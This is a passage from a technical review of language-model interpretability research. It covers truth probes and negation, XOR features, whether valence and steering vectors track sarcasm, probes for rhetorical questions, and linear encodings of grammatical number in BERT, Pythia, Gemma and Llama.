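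Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.10. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked in a closely related model, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, and t_P was declining. If these figures reflect the squared lengths of the two vectors, the formula |t_G|² − |t_P|² predicts reversal at layer 7, chance performance at layer 12 and success in later layers. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as one stage in a transition across layers, not a universal property of truth in these models.

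Early layers probably register whether "Paris" goes with "France", and later layers incorporate the effect of "not". This timing roughly agrees with Zhou and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B, in which attention carried information about the negated phrase to the end of the prompt around layer 14. The claim that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity can't be quite right, because affirmative statements all have the same polarity, and a probe that detected only polarity could not tell the true ones from the false ones.

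Bao and colleagues used only one layer in each model, which helps to explain their results. They chose layer 12 or 13 for the smaller models and layer 33 for the 70B models, counting from zero. A capable model may have finished processing the negation by the chosen layer, while a weaker one may need more layers or never manage it. In Llama-2-7B, the separation between true and false statements peaked clearly only for Spanish vocabulary, which suggests that a later layer would not help much on the other topics. Settling this would require scanning every layer of that model with probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements, which neither study did.

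Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their experiments. They argue that the affirmative and general directions come closer together as models improve, so a method that separates them is less useful. In a trial on yes/no questions, TTPD's output resembled that of the difference-in-means probe, and the two methods were within about three points of each other in the table above.

### "And", "or" and counting

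Truth probes seem to work well on statements joined by "and" or "or", though these are easier tests than they look. Bürger and colleagues found that a direction trained on affirmative and negated statements also separated true from false sentences of the forms "It is the case both that … and that …" and "either … or". Adding both forms to the training data improved the results only slightly. Bao and colleagues found that all four kinds of probe did better than chance on both forms in Llama-3.1-8B, though "or" was clearly harder on three of the six topics.

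A model could pass these tests by adding up the truth values of the two claims, counting +1 for each true claim and −1 for each false one. The total is then 2, 0 or −2. An "and" sentence is true only at 2, and an "or" sentence is false only at −2, so within each type the true sentences always have a higher total than the false ones. The AUROC would be 1 for both types even if the model did not distinguish "and" from "or".

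To test whether a model has processed "and" or "or", a researcher would have to use sentences with one true claim and one false one, and check that a probe ranks the "or" sentence above the "and" sentence. The two claims' scores add up to 0 in both sentences, but only the "or" sentence is true. Negation is a more demanding test partly because adding up scores doesn't work for it, since "not" lowers the score of a true claim and raises that of a false one.

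Counting causes more trouble. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A probe trained on sentences listing two cities told true from false almost perfectly, perhaps because the model only has to check that both cities are in the country. Performance dropped with three cities. On lists of five, a probe trained on lists of that length scored about 0.82, while the probe trained on lists of two scored only 0.57.

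The same happened with arithmetic statements. Probes did well on those with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and much worse on those with two or three, which were also longer. It isn't clear whether the models failed to work out the answers or represented them in a way the probes could not read, because Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' own answers.

Even for simple facts, the truth direction depends on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For plain, negated and "and"-joined statements about cities, the truth direction with this prompt was almost at right angles to the one without the question. Replacing the question with a meaningless sentence of the same length also changed the direction, but less. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore fail when the user asks the model to judge them,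 and performance did fall sharply at some layers.

### XORs that a model has no obvious use for

The failure on negated statements could be one case of a wider problem. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks used statements about cities and the negations of those statements, with "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes on Llama-2-13B could read the name, the presence of "not" and the truth of the statement. They could also read the XORs of these features with nearly perfect accuracy.

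The XOR of truth and "not" is the feature that t_P represents, but the XOR of the name and "not" has no apparent use.

If every feature formed strong XORs with every other, a truth probe could fail whenever a feature that was constant in its training data changed. For example, a probe trained only on statements that start with "Alice:" would learn the sum of the truth direction and the direction for the XOR of truth with the name, just as a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns t_G + t_P. If the two directions were equally long, the probe would perform at chance on statements that start with "Bob:". Researchers can add negated statements to the training data, but no dataset can vary every feature that a model might represent.

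The truth probe that Marks trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but probes transferred much worse from affirmative to negated statements. This suggests that the XOR of truth with the name is weak and the XOR of truth with "not" is strong. Marks's plots also suggest that arbitrary XORs are weak, because "not" and the name varied along the first and third principal components, but their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. If an XOR direction is a third as long as the truth direction, the formula implies that a probe keeps 80 per cent of its original margin on the new data, which is enough for most purposes.

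It is less clear why the useless XORs exist. They could arise by chance, since a large network combines its features in so many nonlinear ways that some direction might match the XOR. To test this, Marks shuffled the weights of Llama-2-13B. Probes could still read the name and "not", but the probe for their XOR did no better than the 75 per cent that a probe can reach when the network does not represent the XOR. One commenter objected that a shuffled network is a poor comparison, because only a trained network has general-purpose representations from which probes can read many features. The interference explanation described earlier also depends on computation that a model learns in training.

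Other commenters found a flaw in the data. Some probes on the shuffled network scored below 50 per cent, which should not happen if the training and test sets are independent. Both sets came from one small, balanced collection of statements, so if "India" appeared mostly in true statements in the training set, it had to appear mostly in false ones in the test set. Marks agreed and repeated the experiment with 10,000 new inputs. The flaw tends to lower scores, so it doesn't explain the nearly perfect scores in the normal model.

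The number of dimensions in a model's activations also limits how many XORs it can represent linearly. With *n* features, there are about 2ⁿ groups whose XOR could be taken. One commenter proved that a linear probe can read all of these XORs only if the activations have at least about 2^(*n*/2) dimensions. For 25 features, that is about 5,800, more than the 5,120 dimensions of Llama-2-13B, so the model can represent only some of the possible XORs. Marks's experiments concerned XORs of pairs, which are much less demanding because 25 features form only 300 pairs.

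For truth probes, the number of XORs matters less than their strength. Researchers can find the harmful ones by holding a feature constant in training and varying it in the test, as Levinstein and Herrmann did with "not". Other obvious features to test are the statement's language, who the speaker is, and whether a question is present.

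## Does a model's internal state follow the words of a sarcastic remark or its intention?

The valence that researchers read from a model's internal state is lower when praise follows a bad event than when the same praise follows a good one, so it doesn't depend on the words of the praise alone. It may follow the speaker's intention or just the event, and the most direct test so far doesn't separate the two. Whether sarcasm has its own direction is even less certain, because adding a "sarcasm vector" to a model rarely makes it sarcastic.

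Verbal irony is a contrast between the literal meaning of a speaker's words and what the speaker means by them. Sarcasm is criticism or mockery, often in the form of irony. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) defines sarcasm more exactly, as a remark whose literal valence has a different sign from the valence people would normally expect in that situation. For example, "Great service" is sarcastic when said about a late train, because the words are positive and people would expect a complaint.

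But a mismatch alone doesn't prove sarcasm. This definition also covers praise after a neutral event, since neutral and positive are different signs. Inoshita and Mizuno therefore add a separate score for the speaker's intention. Their system gets the scores by prompting language models and combines them with logistic regression. They report that it needs both the mismatch and the intention to work well.

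Testing whether a model has a direction for sarcasm takes a different experiment from testing whether its valence direction follows the speaker's intention. A model could track intended valence by inferring what each speaker meant, without having a direction for sarcasm. It could also have a direction that marks sarcasm while its valence direction still follows the words.

### Valence after sarcastic praise

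The most direct test of valence comes from robotics. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model's activations to control a robot's face. They wanted its expression to suit the situation as well as the words, and they used sarcasm to test this.

Their valence direction comes from the matrix that converts a model's final activation into logits. This matrix has one row of weights for each token. They averaged the rows for 50 very positive words and subtracted the average for 50 very negative ones, choosing the words from a lexicon of human ratings. To check the direction, they scored words they had not used to build it. The rank correlation between these scores and human valence ratings was between 0.76 and 0.84 in six models.

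They then built 200 triplets, each with three short texts. Every text has one sentence of context followed by a quotation. In the style of the earlier examples, a triplet might be:

- Sarcastic: the train came three hours late, and a passenger says "Great service."
- Sincere: the train came on time, and a passenger says "Great service."
- Literally negative: the train came three hours late, and a passenger says "Terrible service."

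In Qwen2.5-0.5B, valence at the end of the text was on average 0.19 lower for the sarcastic version than for the sincere one, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the main positive word in the quotation, it was 0.22 lower. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.20 lower at the end and 0.16 lower at the main positive word. Since the quotations are identical, the differences must come from the context.

The sarcastic and literally negative versions had similar valence, differing by less than 0.15 in 81.5 per cent of the triplets. But this margin is wide compared with the average effect of 0.19. Even if the sarcastic version's valence fell only halfway from the sincere level to the negative one, many pairs would still differ by less than 0.15.

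A shift of 0.19 is about a tenth of the scale, and it doesn't imply that the valence changes sign. If the valence fell from 0.30 to 0.11, for example, the model would still represent the sarcastic remark as mildly positive.

### The speaker's intention or the late train?

The sarcastic and literally negative texts both describe a bad event, while the sincere texts describe a good one. A reading that depended only on the event, regardless of the quotation, would therefore show the same pattern as one that depended on the speaker's intention.

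The table shows what four simple rules predict. The experiment included only the first three kinds of text.

| Text | Follows the words | Follows the event | Negative if either is negative | Follows the intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere praise, good event | + | + | + | + |
| Sarcastic praise, bad event | + | − | − | − |
| Criticism, bad event | − | − | − | − |
| Sincere criticism, good event | − | + | − | − |
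| Sincere praise, bad event | + | − | − | + |

The results count against the first rule but fit the other three. The most important untested condition is criticism after a good event, such as "The train came on time. Terrible service." If valence stayed high, the model's internal state would be following the event alone, whereas a drop would mean that the words also matter.

The reading from a model's internal state could be negative whenever either the event or the words are negative, whatever the speaker intends. Sincere praise after a bad event would test this, but the text has to make the sincerity clear. For example, a passenger could say "Great service" after a late train in every text, and only an earlier sentence would change, describing her either as someone who always means what she says or as someone who is always sarcastic. People would also need to rate the texts, because a complaint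 after a good event can sound like a joke.

The late train is a particularly plausible explanation because of how the valence direction was built. Apart from scaling, projecting the final activation onto this direction gives the average logit of the 50 positive words minus the average logit of the 50 negative ones. The reading at "Great" therefore measures whether the model predicts a positive or negative word next, not how it interprets "Great". A story about a late train makes negative words more likely whatever the passenger means.

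As a check, Liu, Huang and colleagues could measure the valence in their existing texts at the end of the context, before the quotation begins. If the description of the late train had already lowered it by 0.19, the sarcastic remark would have contributed little.

The experiment also does not show whether the model still represents the literal valence elsewhere. It uses one direction in the final layer, so a different direction, or the same kind of direction in a middle layer, might still show "Great service" as positive. The direction that Tigges and colleagues found in film reviews would be a good one to test.

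### Adding irony and sarcasm to a model

Steering is one way to test whether sarcasm itself has a direction. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) steered models towards metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in up to six languages. They used Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-3-8B-Instruct.

For each language and figure of speech, the researchers took up to 500 examples from existing datasets and an equal number of literal image captions. The steering vector was the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token. To test it, they had the model continue a new caption, such as a description of a woman on the phone, with no instruction about style. They added the vector in one layer at every token of the prompt, scaled to the length of a typical activation, which is a large change. Another language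 model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

The table gives the number of combinations of model and language in which a vector from the same language produced a statistically significant increase. It also gives the average rates before and after steering with vectors from other languages.

| Figure of speech | Significant increases, same language | Average rate, vectors from other languages |
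|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 21 of 24 | 32.2% to 49.4% |
| Idiom | 20 of 24 | 5.8% to 11.4% |
| Irony | 14 of 24 | 2.6% to 7.7% |
| Sarcasm | 6 of 16 | 1.3% to 2.3% |

The irony vectors sometimes worked well. In Qwen3-32B, they raised the rate of irony by 29.4 percentage points in German and 22.8 in Bengali, but only 1.8 in Chinese. With the Chinese irony vector added, Ministral continued the caption about the phone call with a speaker who says "Great" when she discovers that the whole office can hear her.

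Sarcasm was much harder to produce. In Qwen3-8B, the English vector left the rate at 0.4 per cent, but in Qwen3-32B the rate rose by 7.6 points in English and 9.8 in Italian. Across all models, vectors from other languages significantly increased sarcasm in 10 of 48 comparisons and significantly reduced it in 2.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues tried the English sarcasm vector at four strengths in Qwen3-8B, and the rate never exceeded 1 per cent. At one and a half times the usual strength, 72 per cent of the continuations that the judge could score were mostly or completely incoherent.

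The task may partly explain this result. Sarcasm usually needs a target, and an image caption rarely gives a writer anything to mock, so a vector might encode sarcasm well and still have little effect on a description of a kitchen. Prompts about late trains, broken phones and bad meals would be a fairer test.

### Sarcasm or the style of sarcastic texts?

The vectors contain much more than the figure of speech. The English irony examples are tweets, which are more likely than image captions to contain opinions, slang and the word "I". Sarcastic texts probably also have a characteristic tone, and Du and colleagues found that models can represent tone separately from valence. Liu, Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors can reflect genre, register and wording.

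In one of several controls, random vectors of the same length usually left the rates close to those without steering. The overall effect therefore depends on the direction of the vectors, but this control doesn't show whether the vectors represent irony or the style of tweets.

A more informative control replaced the captions with literal examples from the same datasets as the figurative ones. This made the styles more similar, so a vector that worked only because of genre should have become weaker. In Qwen3-8B, the average gain for irony instead rose from 2.3 to 13.5 points on a set of Wikipedia sentences. This is good evidence that the Qwen irony vectors contain something besides the difference between tweets and captions. In Llama, however, the irony vectors had almost no effect with either comparison set.

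For sarcasm, the same control gave an average gain of only 0.3 points in both models. In a related test, vectors from other languages did not increase sarcasm in any of 12 comparisons. The effect was too small for the control to show whether the sarcasm vectors capture sarcasm or style.

In another control, Liu, Zhan and colleagues tried to produce each figure of speech with the average of the vectors for the other three. For irony, they used metaphor, idiom and sarcasm. Across all four figures in English and Chinese, the matching vectors raised the average rate from 16.1 to 25.3 per cent. The mismatched vectors raised it to 22.8 per cent, a gain nearly three quarters as large, and in Llama and Ministral they worked about as well as the matching ones. Much of the effect seems to come from a general shift towards expressive or figurative writing.

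Vectors averaged over several languages were often more effective than a language's own vector. In Qwen3-32B, the average of the other languages' irony vectors raised English irony by 30.8 points, compared with 10.4 for the English vector. Averaging should remove features specific to one language, but not features that all the datasets share. Since all the vectors came from comparisons with captions, the difference in genre would remain in the average.

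Liu, Zhan and colleagues also tested metaphor vectors made from pairs of sentences with similar meanings, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and a literal paraphrase. These vectors worked well, but they did not run an equivalent test for sarcasm. That would be difficult because a literal paraphrase of "Great service" is something like "Terrible service". The pair keeps the intended meaning but reverses the literal valence, so the vector would contain literal valence as well as any representation of sarcasm. Pairing the same words with different events would avoid this problem, but then the vector would contain the valence of the event.

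### Evidence from rhetorical questions

Linear probes trained to detect sarcasm in large language models seem to be rare, and there is little evidence on whether they would find the same direction in different datasets. The closest evidence concerns rhetorical questions, which also have a literal form that differs from their purpose. Someone who asks "Who would ever agree with this?" usually wants to criticise rather than get an answer.

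In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the models 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the tweet before it, and 971 from Reddit, each with its surrounding paragraph.

The probes worked well within each dataset. Logistic regression had an AUROC (0.5 is chance) of about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other still had an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8.

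The probes nevertheless disagreed about which questions were most rhetorical. Yao, Anand and colleagues ranked the same questions with a probe from each dataset and compared the top fifths. The two groups often had less than a third of their questions in common (a Jaccard index below 0.2), only slightly more than the fifth expected by chance. The bottom fifths overlapped more, which suggests that genuine questions are more alike than rhetorical ones.

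The top-ranked examples give some idea of the difference. Those for the Reddit direction tended to be questions that help build a long argument, such as "Why not?" followed by the writer's own answer. Those for the Twitter direction tended to be short jokes and expressions of surprise, though one of the top three was a genuine request for information that looked rhetorical.

The top 1 per cent of Reddit paragraphs averaged 189 tokens when ranked by the Reddit direction and 126 when ranked by the Twitter direction. Yao, Anand and colleagues take this difference as support for their interpretation. But the average Reddit paragraph had about 59 tokens, so long texts tended to rank higher on both directions, and each top 1 per cent contains only about ten paragraphs.

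The probe directions from the two datasets had cosines of about 0.2 to 0.4 with each other. This is too low for them to be the same direction, but they could still share a component. For example, two probes (0.55, 0.84, 0) and (0.55, 0, 0.84) would have a cosine of about 0.3 and share the first axis. That axis might represent rhetorical questions in general, while the other two represent long arguments and short jokes. The Reddit probes also had only 384 training examples, so some of the difference may be noise.

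The study is therefore stronger evidence that no single direction captures everything about rhetorical questions than that they share no direction at all. The same could easily be true of sarcasm, which includes false praise, exaggeration, mock politeness and some rhetorical questions. A good AUROC on a new dataset would not be enough to show that a sarcasm probe detects a single common feature.

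### Who decides what counts as sarcasm?

A probe for sarcasm also needs reliable labels, which are hard to get. One easy method is to collect posts that the writers tagged "#sarcasm", remove the tag and treat the posts as sarcastic. This produces errors in both directions, because some writers use the tag to discuss sarcasm and most sarcastic posts don't have it. Writers may also add the tag because the words alone don't reveal the sarcasm, in which case removing it removes the only evidence.

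Random labelling errors would do relatively little harm to a difference-in-means vector. If 20 per cent of the examples in each class had the wrong label, the vector would shrink to 60 per cent of its length but point in the same direction. Systematic errors are worse because they can change its direction. If writers tag posts as sarcastic only when readers might misunderstand them, the vector will partly represent the difference between subtle and obvious sarcasm.

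*Deep and Dense Sarcasm Detection* (2019) tried to avoid noisy labels by using a dataset of formal text. If the sarcastic and sincere texts in such a dataset come from different publications, a classifier could learn to recognise the publication rather than the sarcasm. The paper also describes older systems that used signs such as emoticons, excessive punctuation and quotation marks, or information about the writer's earlier posts. These can help detect sarcasm without showing what the writer meant.

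Researchers can instead ask readers to judge the texts, but readers can judge only what a text suggests, and they may disagree. Researchers can also ask writers to label their own texts. Writers know what they intended, but they may not have conveyed it. For example, a passenger who writes "Great service, as always" may be complaining about a delay that the text never mentions. The passenger would label this sarcastic, but neither a reader nor a language model could know that from the text.

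A model can infer a writer's intention only from the text, so a valence reading cannot be expected to follow sarcasm that the text doesn't reveal. Missing such sarcasm is weak evidence about how the model represents intention. A fair test would use texts whose sarcasm most readers recognise and the writer confirms. Liu, Huang and colleagues built their triplets from iSarcasmEval, a collection of intended sarcasm, and the triplets' explicit contexts should make the speaker's intention clearer.

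### How well models recognise sarcasm

Much of the evidence on how well models recognise sarcasm comes from 2024 models and may underestimate current ones. *SarcasmBench* (2024) concluded that language models still needed considerable improvement. *RAM-SD* (2026) notes that, in evaluations, models have performed well overall but have been sensitive to the prompt and struggled with cultural nuances.

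Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, tested ways of prompting GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two smaller models. One prompt asked the model to identify the surface sentiment, then the true intention, and finally whether they matched. This prompt, and a related method that lets the model choose among several cues, improved the larger models' results by about 3.5 per cent over the best earlier prompting method.

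A different method worked better for the smaller models. It extracted linguistic, contextual and emotional cues, and multiplied their activations together before the model gave its answer. With this method, Llama 3-8B reached an average F1 of 65.2, compared with about 50 for the best earlier prompting method. F1 combines the share of sarcastic texts that the model finds with the share of its "sarcastic" answers that are correct. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the new method trained additional layers on labelled examples. Still, multiplying features is a natural way to detect a mismatch between words and context.

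In a newer steering study, Liu, Zhan and colleagues checked their judge, DeepSeek-v4-flash, on human-labelled texts. Its F1 scores for sarcasm were 99.5 in English, 95.8 in Chinese, 90.1 in Italian and 87.0 in Bengali. But the check only compared sarcasm with literal text, and distinguishing a sarcastic remark from sincere praise in the same style is likely to be harder.

Recognising sarcasm is also different from using a sarcastic text correctly. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (*Reading with Intent*, 2025) gave Llama 2 and Qwen2 models factual questions and relevant passages. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points when the passages stated the same facts sarcastically. Rewriting the sarcastic passages in a neutral tone raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points.

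Removing sarcasm may not explain the whole improvement. Llama-2-70B answered 47.6 per cent of questions correctly with the original passages, 46.4 per cent with the sarcastic ones and 52.3 per cent with the neutral rewrites. Since the model did better with the rewrites than with the originals, rewriting may have made the information clearer in other ways. When some of the sarcastic passages were also false, rewriting changed average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

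How researchers ask about meaning can matter more than which model they test. In *As Easy as Rocket Science*, Owers, Simpson and Lewis (2026) tested models on figurative sentences, including ironic similes such as "She's as gentle as a shark". The models had to choose between two literal interpretations, such as "She's very gentle" and "She's vicious". When asked directly which was better, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B performed about as well as people, who chose correctly 94.6 per cent of the time.

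Another test measured how likely each interpretation was to follow the sentence and a phrase such as "In other words". Llama-3.1-405B was only 74 per cent accurate on this test. A model can therefore give the right interpretation when asked, even if it often assigns the wrong one a higher probability when predicting text. The valence reading in *Emo-H2A* also depends on which words the model is likely to produce next, so it could miss an interpretation that the model would give if asked.

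## Is there one direction for plural?

Language models represent grammatical number linearly, but along several directions. BERT has one set of directions for nouns and another for verbs, and a small Pythia model has separate plural features for people and for objects. A phrase can also refer to several things without containing a plural noun, as "Mary and her sister" does. A model has to use "them" to refer to both women, and the evidence about how it does so concerns attention heads, not directions.

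### From "apple" to "apples"

The idea of a plural direction comes from the word vectors of 2013, in which each word has one fixed vector. Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from "apple" to "apples" is nearly the same as the step from "car" to "cars". Past tenses behave similarly. Millière notes that the step from "walk" to "walked" is parallel to the one from "swim" to "swam". The shared step must come from the contexts in which the words occur, because the method treats each word as a single unit and doesn't use its spelling.

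In 2022, Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues found that the shift from singular to plural in English word vectors differs with the semantic class of the noun. This variation is compatible with a common plural direction. Suppose nouns for people shift by (1, 0.5) and nouns for fruit by (1, −0.5). The average shift, (1, 0), separates singular from plural in both classes, but adding it to the vector for "apple" doesn't quite give the vector for "apples".

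Park and colleagues looked for the same regularity in a language model's output. A model gives each token a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ), where λ is the final activation for the text so far and γ is the token's own row of output weights. It follows that

ln [P("apples") / P("apple")] = λ·(γ("apples") − γ("apple")).

If the difference in brackets is nearly the same for every noun, then moving λ in one direction makes all plurals more likely relative to their singulars. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that, under their definition, a direction represents a two-valued concept only if adding a multiple of it to the activation makes the concept more probable. In Llama-2-7B, the differences between singular and plural nouns lined up with a shared direction better than differences between random words did. This is evidence for a direction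 for writing plural nouns, but the model might use other directions when it reads a plural noun or chooses a verb to go with it.

### Separate directions for nouns and verbs

Choosing a verb is a good test of whether a model uses grammatical number, because the verb has to agree with its subject even when another noun is nearer, as in "The keys to the cabinet are".

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues studied this in BERT with sentences from Wikipedia. They hid the verb and compared the probabilities BERT assigned to its singular and plural forms. In "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", BERT succeeds if it assigns a higher probability to "goes" than to "go".

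Linear probes could read number from nouns and visible verbs almost perfectly at every layer. At the hidden verb, number was absent at first and built up over the first seven layers. But the noun and verb probes had learned different directions, which were roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly at right angles later. In the lower layers, a probe trained on verbs systematically misclassified nouns, and vice versa. Lasri and colleagues suggest that the cause is ambiguous words such as "hit", which can be a singular noun or a plural verb. The ending *-s*, which marks plural on nouns and singular on verbs, could have the same effect.

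A probe trained on nouns and verbs together was also perfectly accurate, which shows that a probe can easily suggest a shared direction the model doesn't have. Suppose plural nouns are at (1, 0), singular nouns at (−1, 0), plural verbs at (0, 1) and singular verbs at (0, −1). A probe along (1, 1) gives +1 for every plural and −1 for every singular, even though nouns and verbs use separate axes.

Lasri and colleagues tested which directions BERT uses for grammatical number. They trained a probe to predict whether a word was singular or plural, removed the probe's direction from BERT's representations, and repeated this until no new probe could predict number. They then measured how much worse BERT became at choosing between singular and plural verb forms.

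- Deleting noun number at the subject lowered accuracy by 27 to 32 percentage points in layers 0 to 5. The loss then shrank, and from layer 9 there was none.
- Deleting verb number at the hidden verb cost 4 points at most up to layer 8, then 29 points at layer 10 and 33 at layer 11.
- Deleting the noun directions at the verb, or the verb directions at the noun, did almost no harm.

Deleting the same number of random directions also had almost no effect, except at layer 0 (the token vectors before the first layer), where it caused a loss of 3 to 6 points. BERT therefore relies on linear encodings of number, with separate encodings for nouns and verbs.

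Directions from the mixed probe affected the noun but had little effect at the hidden verb. The invented values suggest why. Deleting (1, 1) moves plural nouns and singular verbs to the same point, (0.5, −0.5), and singular nouns and plural verbs to (−0.5, 0.5). The procedure then stops because no linear probe trained on both kinds of word can tell singular from plural, even though a noun's number can still be read from its position if the word is known to be a noun.

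The procedure deleted between 17 and 70 directions for nouns, depending on the layer, and between 1 and 44 for hidden verbs. These counts depend partly on how well each probe fits, because a probe whose direction is slightly off leaves behind some information, which the next probe detects. The figures therefore don't show that BERT needs 70 dimensions for number.

Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention to see how number gets from the subject to the verb. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when the hidden verb could not attend to the subject, but by up to 40 when no token could. Much of the information therefore passes through other words in the sentence, so looking only at the noun and verb would miss it.

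### Making BERT choose the wrong verb

Deleting number should leave a model guessing, at about 50 per cent accuracy. Reversing it should make the model choose the wrong verb nearly every time, which is much harder to achieve by accident. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried this in BERT. They found number directions *b*₁ to *b*ₖ by the same repeated probing and changed each activation *a* to

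*a* − α[(*a*·*b*₁)*b*₁ + … + (*a*·*b*ₖ)*b*ₖ].

Setting α to 1 deletes the number coordinates, and setting it to 2 reverses their signs, like the reflection considered earlier for "not". The main results use α = 5, which reverses the coordinates and makes them four times as large, so 1 becomes −4.

The test sentences had a clause between subject and verb, as in "The author that the teacher admires is happy", and BERT had to choose between "is" and "are". It was right 91.7 per cent of the time. After Hao and Linzen changed the activations of all tokens at layer 8, BERT was wrong 84.6 per cent of the time. They got similar results with 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points, so the finding doesn't depend on one training run.

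The experiments tested two, four and eight directions. Eight had the largest effect, and fewer directions had weaker effects of the same kind. A single direction was not tested, so it remains unknown whether one would be enough.

Where the intervention works depends on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular. Changing the representation of that one token in any layer up to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also agrees with "author". Changing "author" alone had no effect there, and neither did changing both words, because BERT had spread the information to other positions.

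In layers 10 to 12, directions learned at the subject had no effect anywhere. When Hao and Linzen learned new directions at the main verb, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6 per cent. This fits Lasri and colleagues' earlier finding that nouns and verbs have separate encodings, and the shift from noun to verb happens at about the same depth in both studies.

The directions also seem to be specific to number. Applying the same change to words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting them, while changing eight random directions in the same way raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of about 53. This comparison probably makes the number directions look more selective than they are. If an adverb's coordinates along the number directions are near zero, multiplying them by −4 changes almost nothing, whereas its coordinates along random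 directions may be large.

*The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) also found that BERT relied on small subspaces for subject-verb agreement, using as few as three dimensions to make fine distinctions between parts of speech.

A stronger claim is that a linear subspace contains all of a model's information about number. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, using a measure based on the model's own output probabilities instead of a trained probe. The measure also accounts for features that merely correlate with number. For example, if texts with plural subjects mention crowds more often, a probe could guess the number from the crowds even after number itself was deleted from the representation. By this measure, deleting a linear subspace removed most, but not all, of the information about verb number.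 For at least one of the concepts they studied, moving the representation within the subspace also gave precise control over the word that two models generated.

### Is singular the opposite of plural or the absence of it?

A direction for grammatical number could work in two ways. Singular and plural nouns might have opposite values, such as −1 and +1, with words that have no number, like "quickly", at 0. Or only plural might be marked, which linguists call a privative arrangement, with plural nouns at 1 and both singular nouns and "quickly" at 0. Comparing singular nouns with plural ones can't distinguish the two arrangements, because the difference-in-means vector points the same way in both.

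Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, argue for the privative arrangement. They worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a very small model with six layers and activations of 512 numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on its token vectors and on the output of each attention and feed-forward layer, then looked for features whose strengths barely overlapped between sentences like "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park".

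They measured the effect on verbs using 367 verb pairs. For each pair they calculated ln[P(singular form) / P(plural form)], giving less weight to verbs the model was unlikely to use. A single pair such as "is" and "are" would have been misleading, because those verbs also form the present progressive, as in "is running", and a feature that affects them might have more to do with tense than with number.

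One feature is active on plural nouns such as "dogs". Attention passes this information to the end of the phrase, where another feature makes plural verbs more likely. To test the link between the two features, Solinsky and Pakhomov gave the noun feature in "The dogs that the woman sees" the value it has for "dog". On average, this moved the verb feature 75 per cent of the way to its singular value. In longer phrases, some of the information passes through the word right after the subject before reaching the end.

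The verb features are not specific to English. The main one for plural verbs also makes the model more likely to write "sont" and "são", French and Portuguese for "are", and "hanno", Italian for "have".

Solinsky and Pakhomov repeated part of the study on the token vectors of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the results for the strongest plural feature in each model. The first figure is the effect of removing the feature from a plural noun, and the second is the effect of adding it to a singular noun. Both are percentages of the normal difference in the model's choice of verb between singular and plural sentences. In the last column, the verb has to agree with "dog".

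| Model | "The man in the park" | "The man that the dog sees" | "The man that the dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 63 / 26 | 64 / 21 | 74 / 19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 47 / 25 | 56 / 26 | 110 / 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 / 67 | 46 / 69 | 88 / 96 |

In Pythia and Gemma, it was easier to make a plural noun behave like a singular one than the reverse. Nearly all the number features on nouns were plural features. Only one token-vector feature in the three models was active on singular nouns, and it was in Llama. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that plural is marked and singular is the default, as many linguists believe is the case in human languages.

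The results for Llama only partly support the idea that singular is simply the absence of plural. Like the other two models, Llama has mostly plural features, but adding its main plural feature changed the verb more than removing it did. The idea gives no reason to expect that difference.

The shortage of singular features may also come from the sparse autoencoder, which is trained to use few features per token. Suppose that singular nouns are at −1 and plural nouns at +1. The autoencoder could use a separate feature for each, or it could include the −1 in the features that "dog" and "dogs" share and add a single plural feature of +2. Since singular nouns are more common than plural ones, the second solution activates fewer features overall. It would also make the plural look like a marked form added to a singular default, even though the model represents both on one axis.

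The unequal effects in Pythia are better evidence, but they may not come from where singular nouns lie. In sentences like "The man that the dog sees", eight plural features passed the test. The effects of removing them one at a time add up to 360 per cent of the normal difference, compared with 79 per cent for adding them, so the features don't contribute independently. Some may overlap, as Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge. Or later layers may make a plural verb more likely than a singular one only when several plural signals are present, so that removing any one of them reverses the preference. Singular would then be the default because of this threshold, even if singular and plural nouns were equally far from zero.

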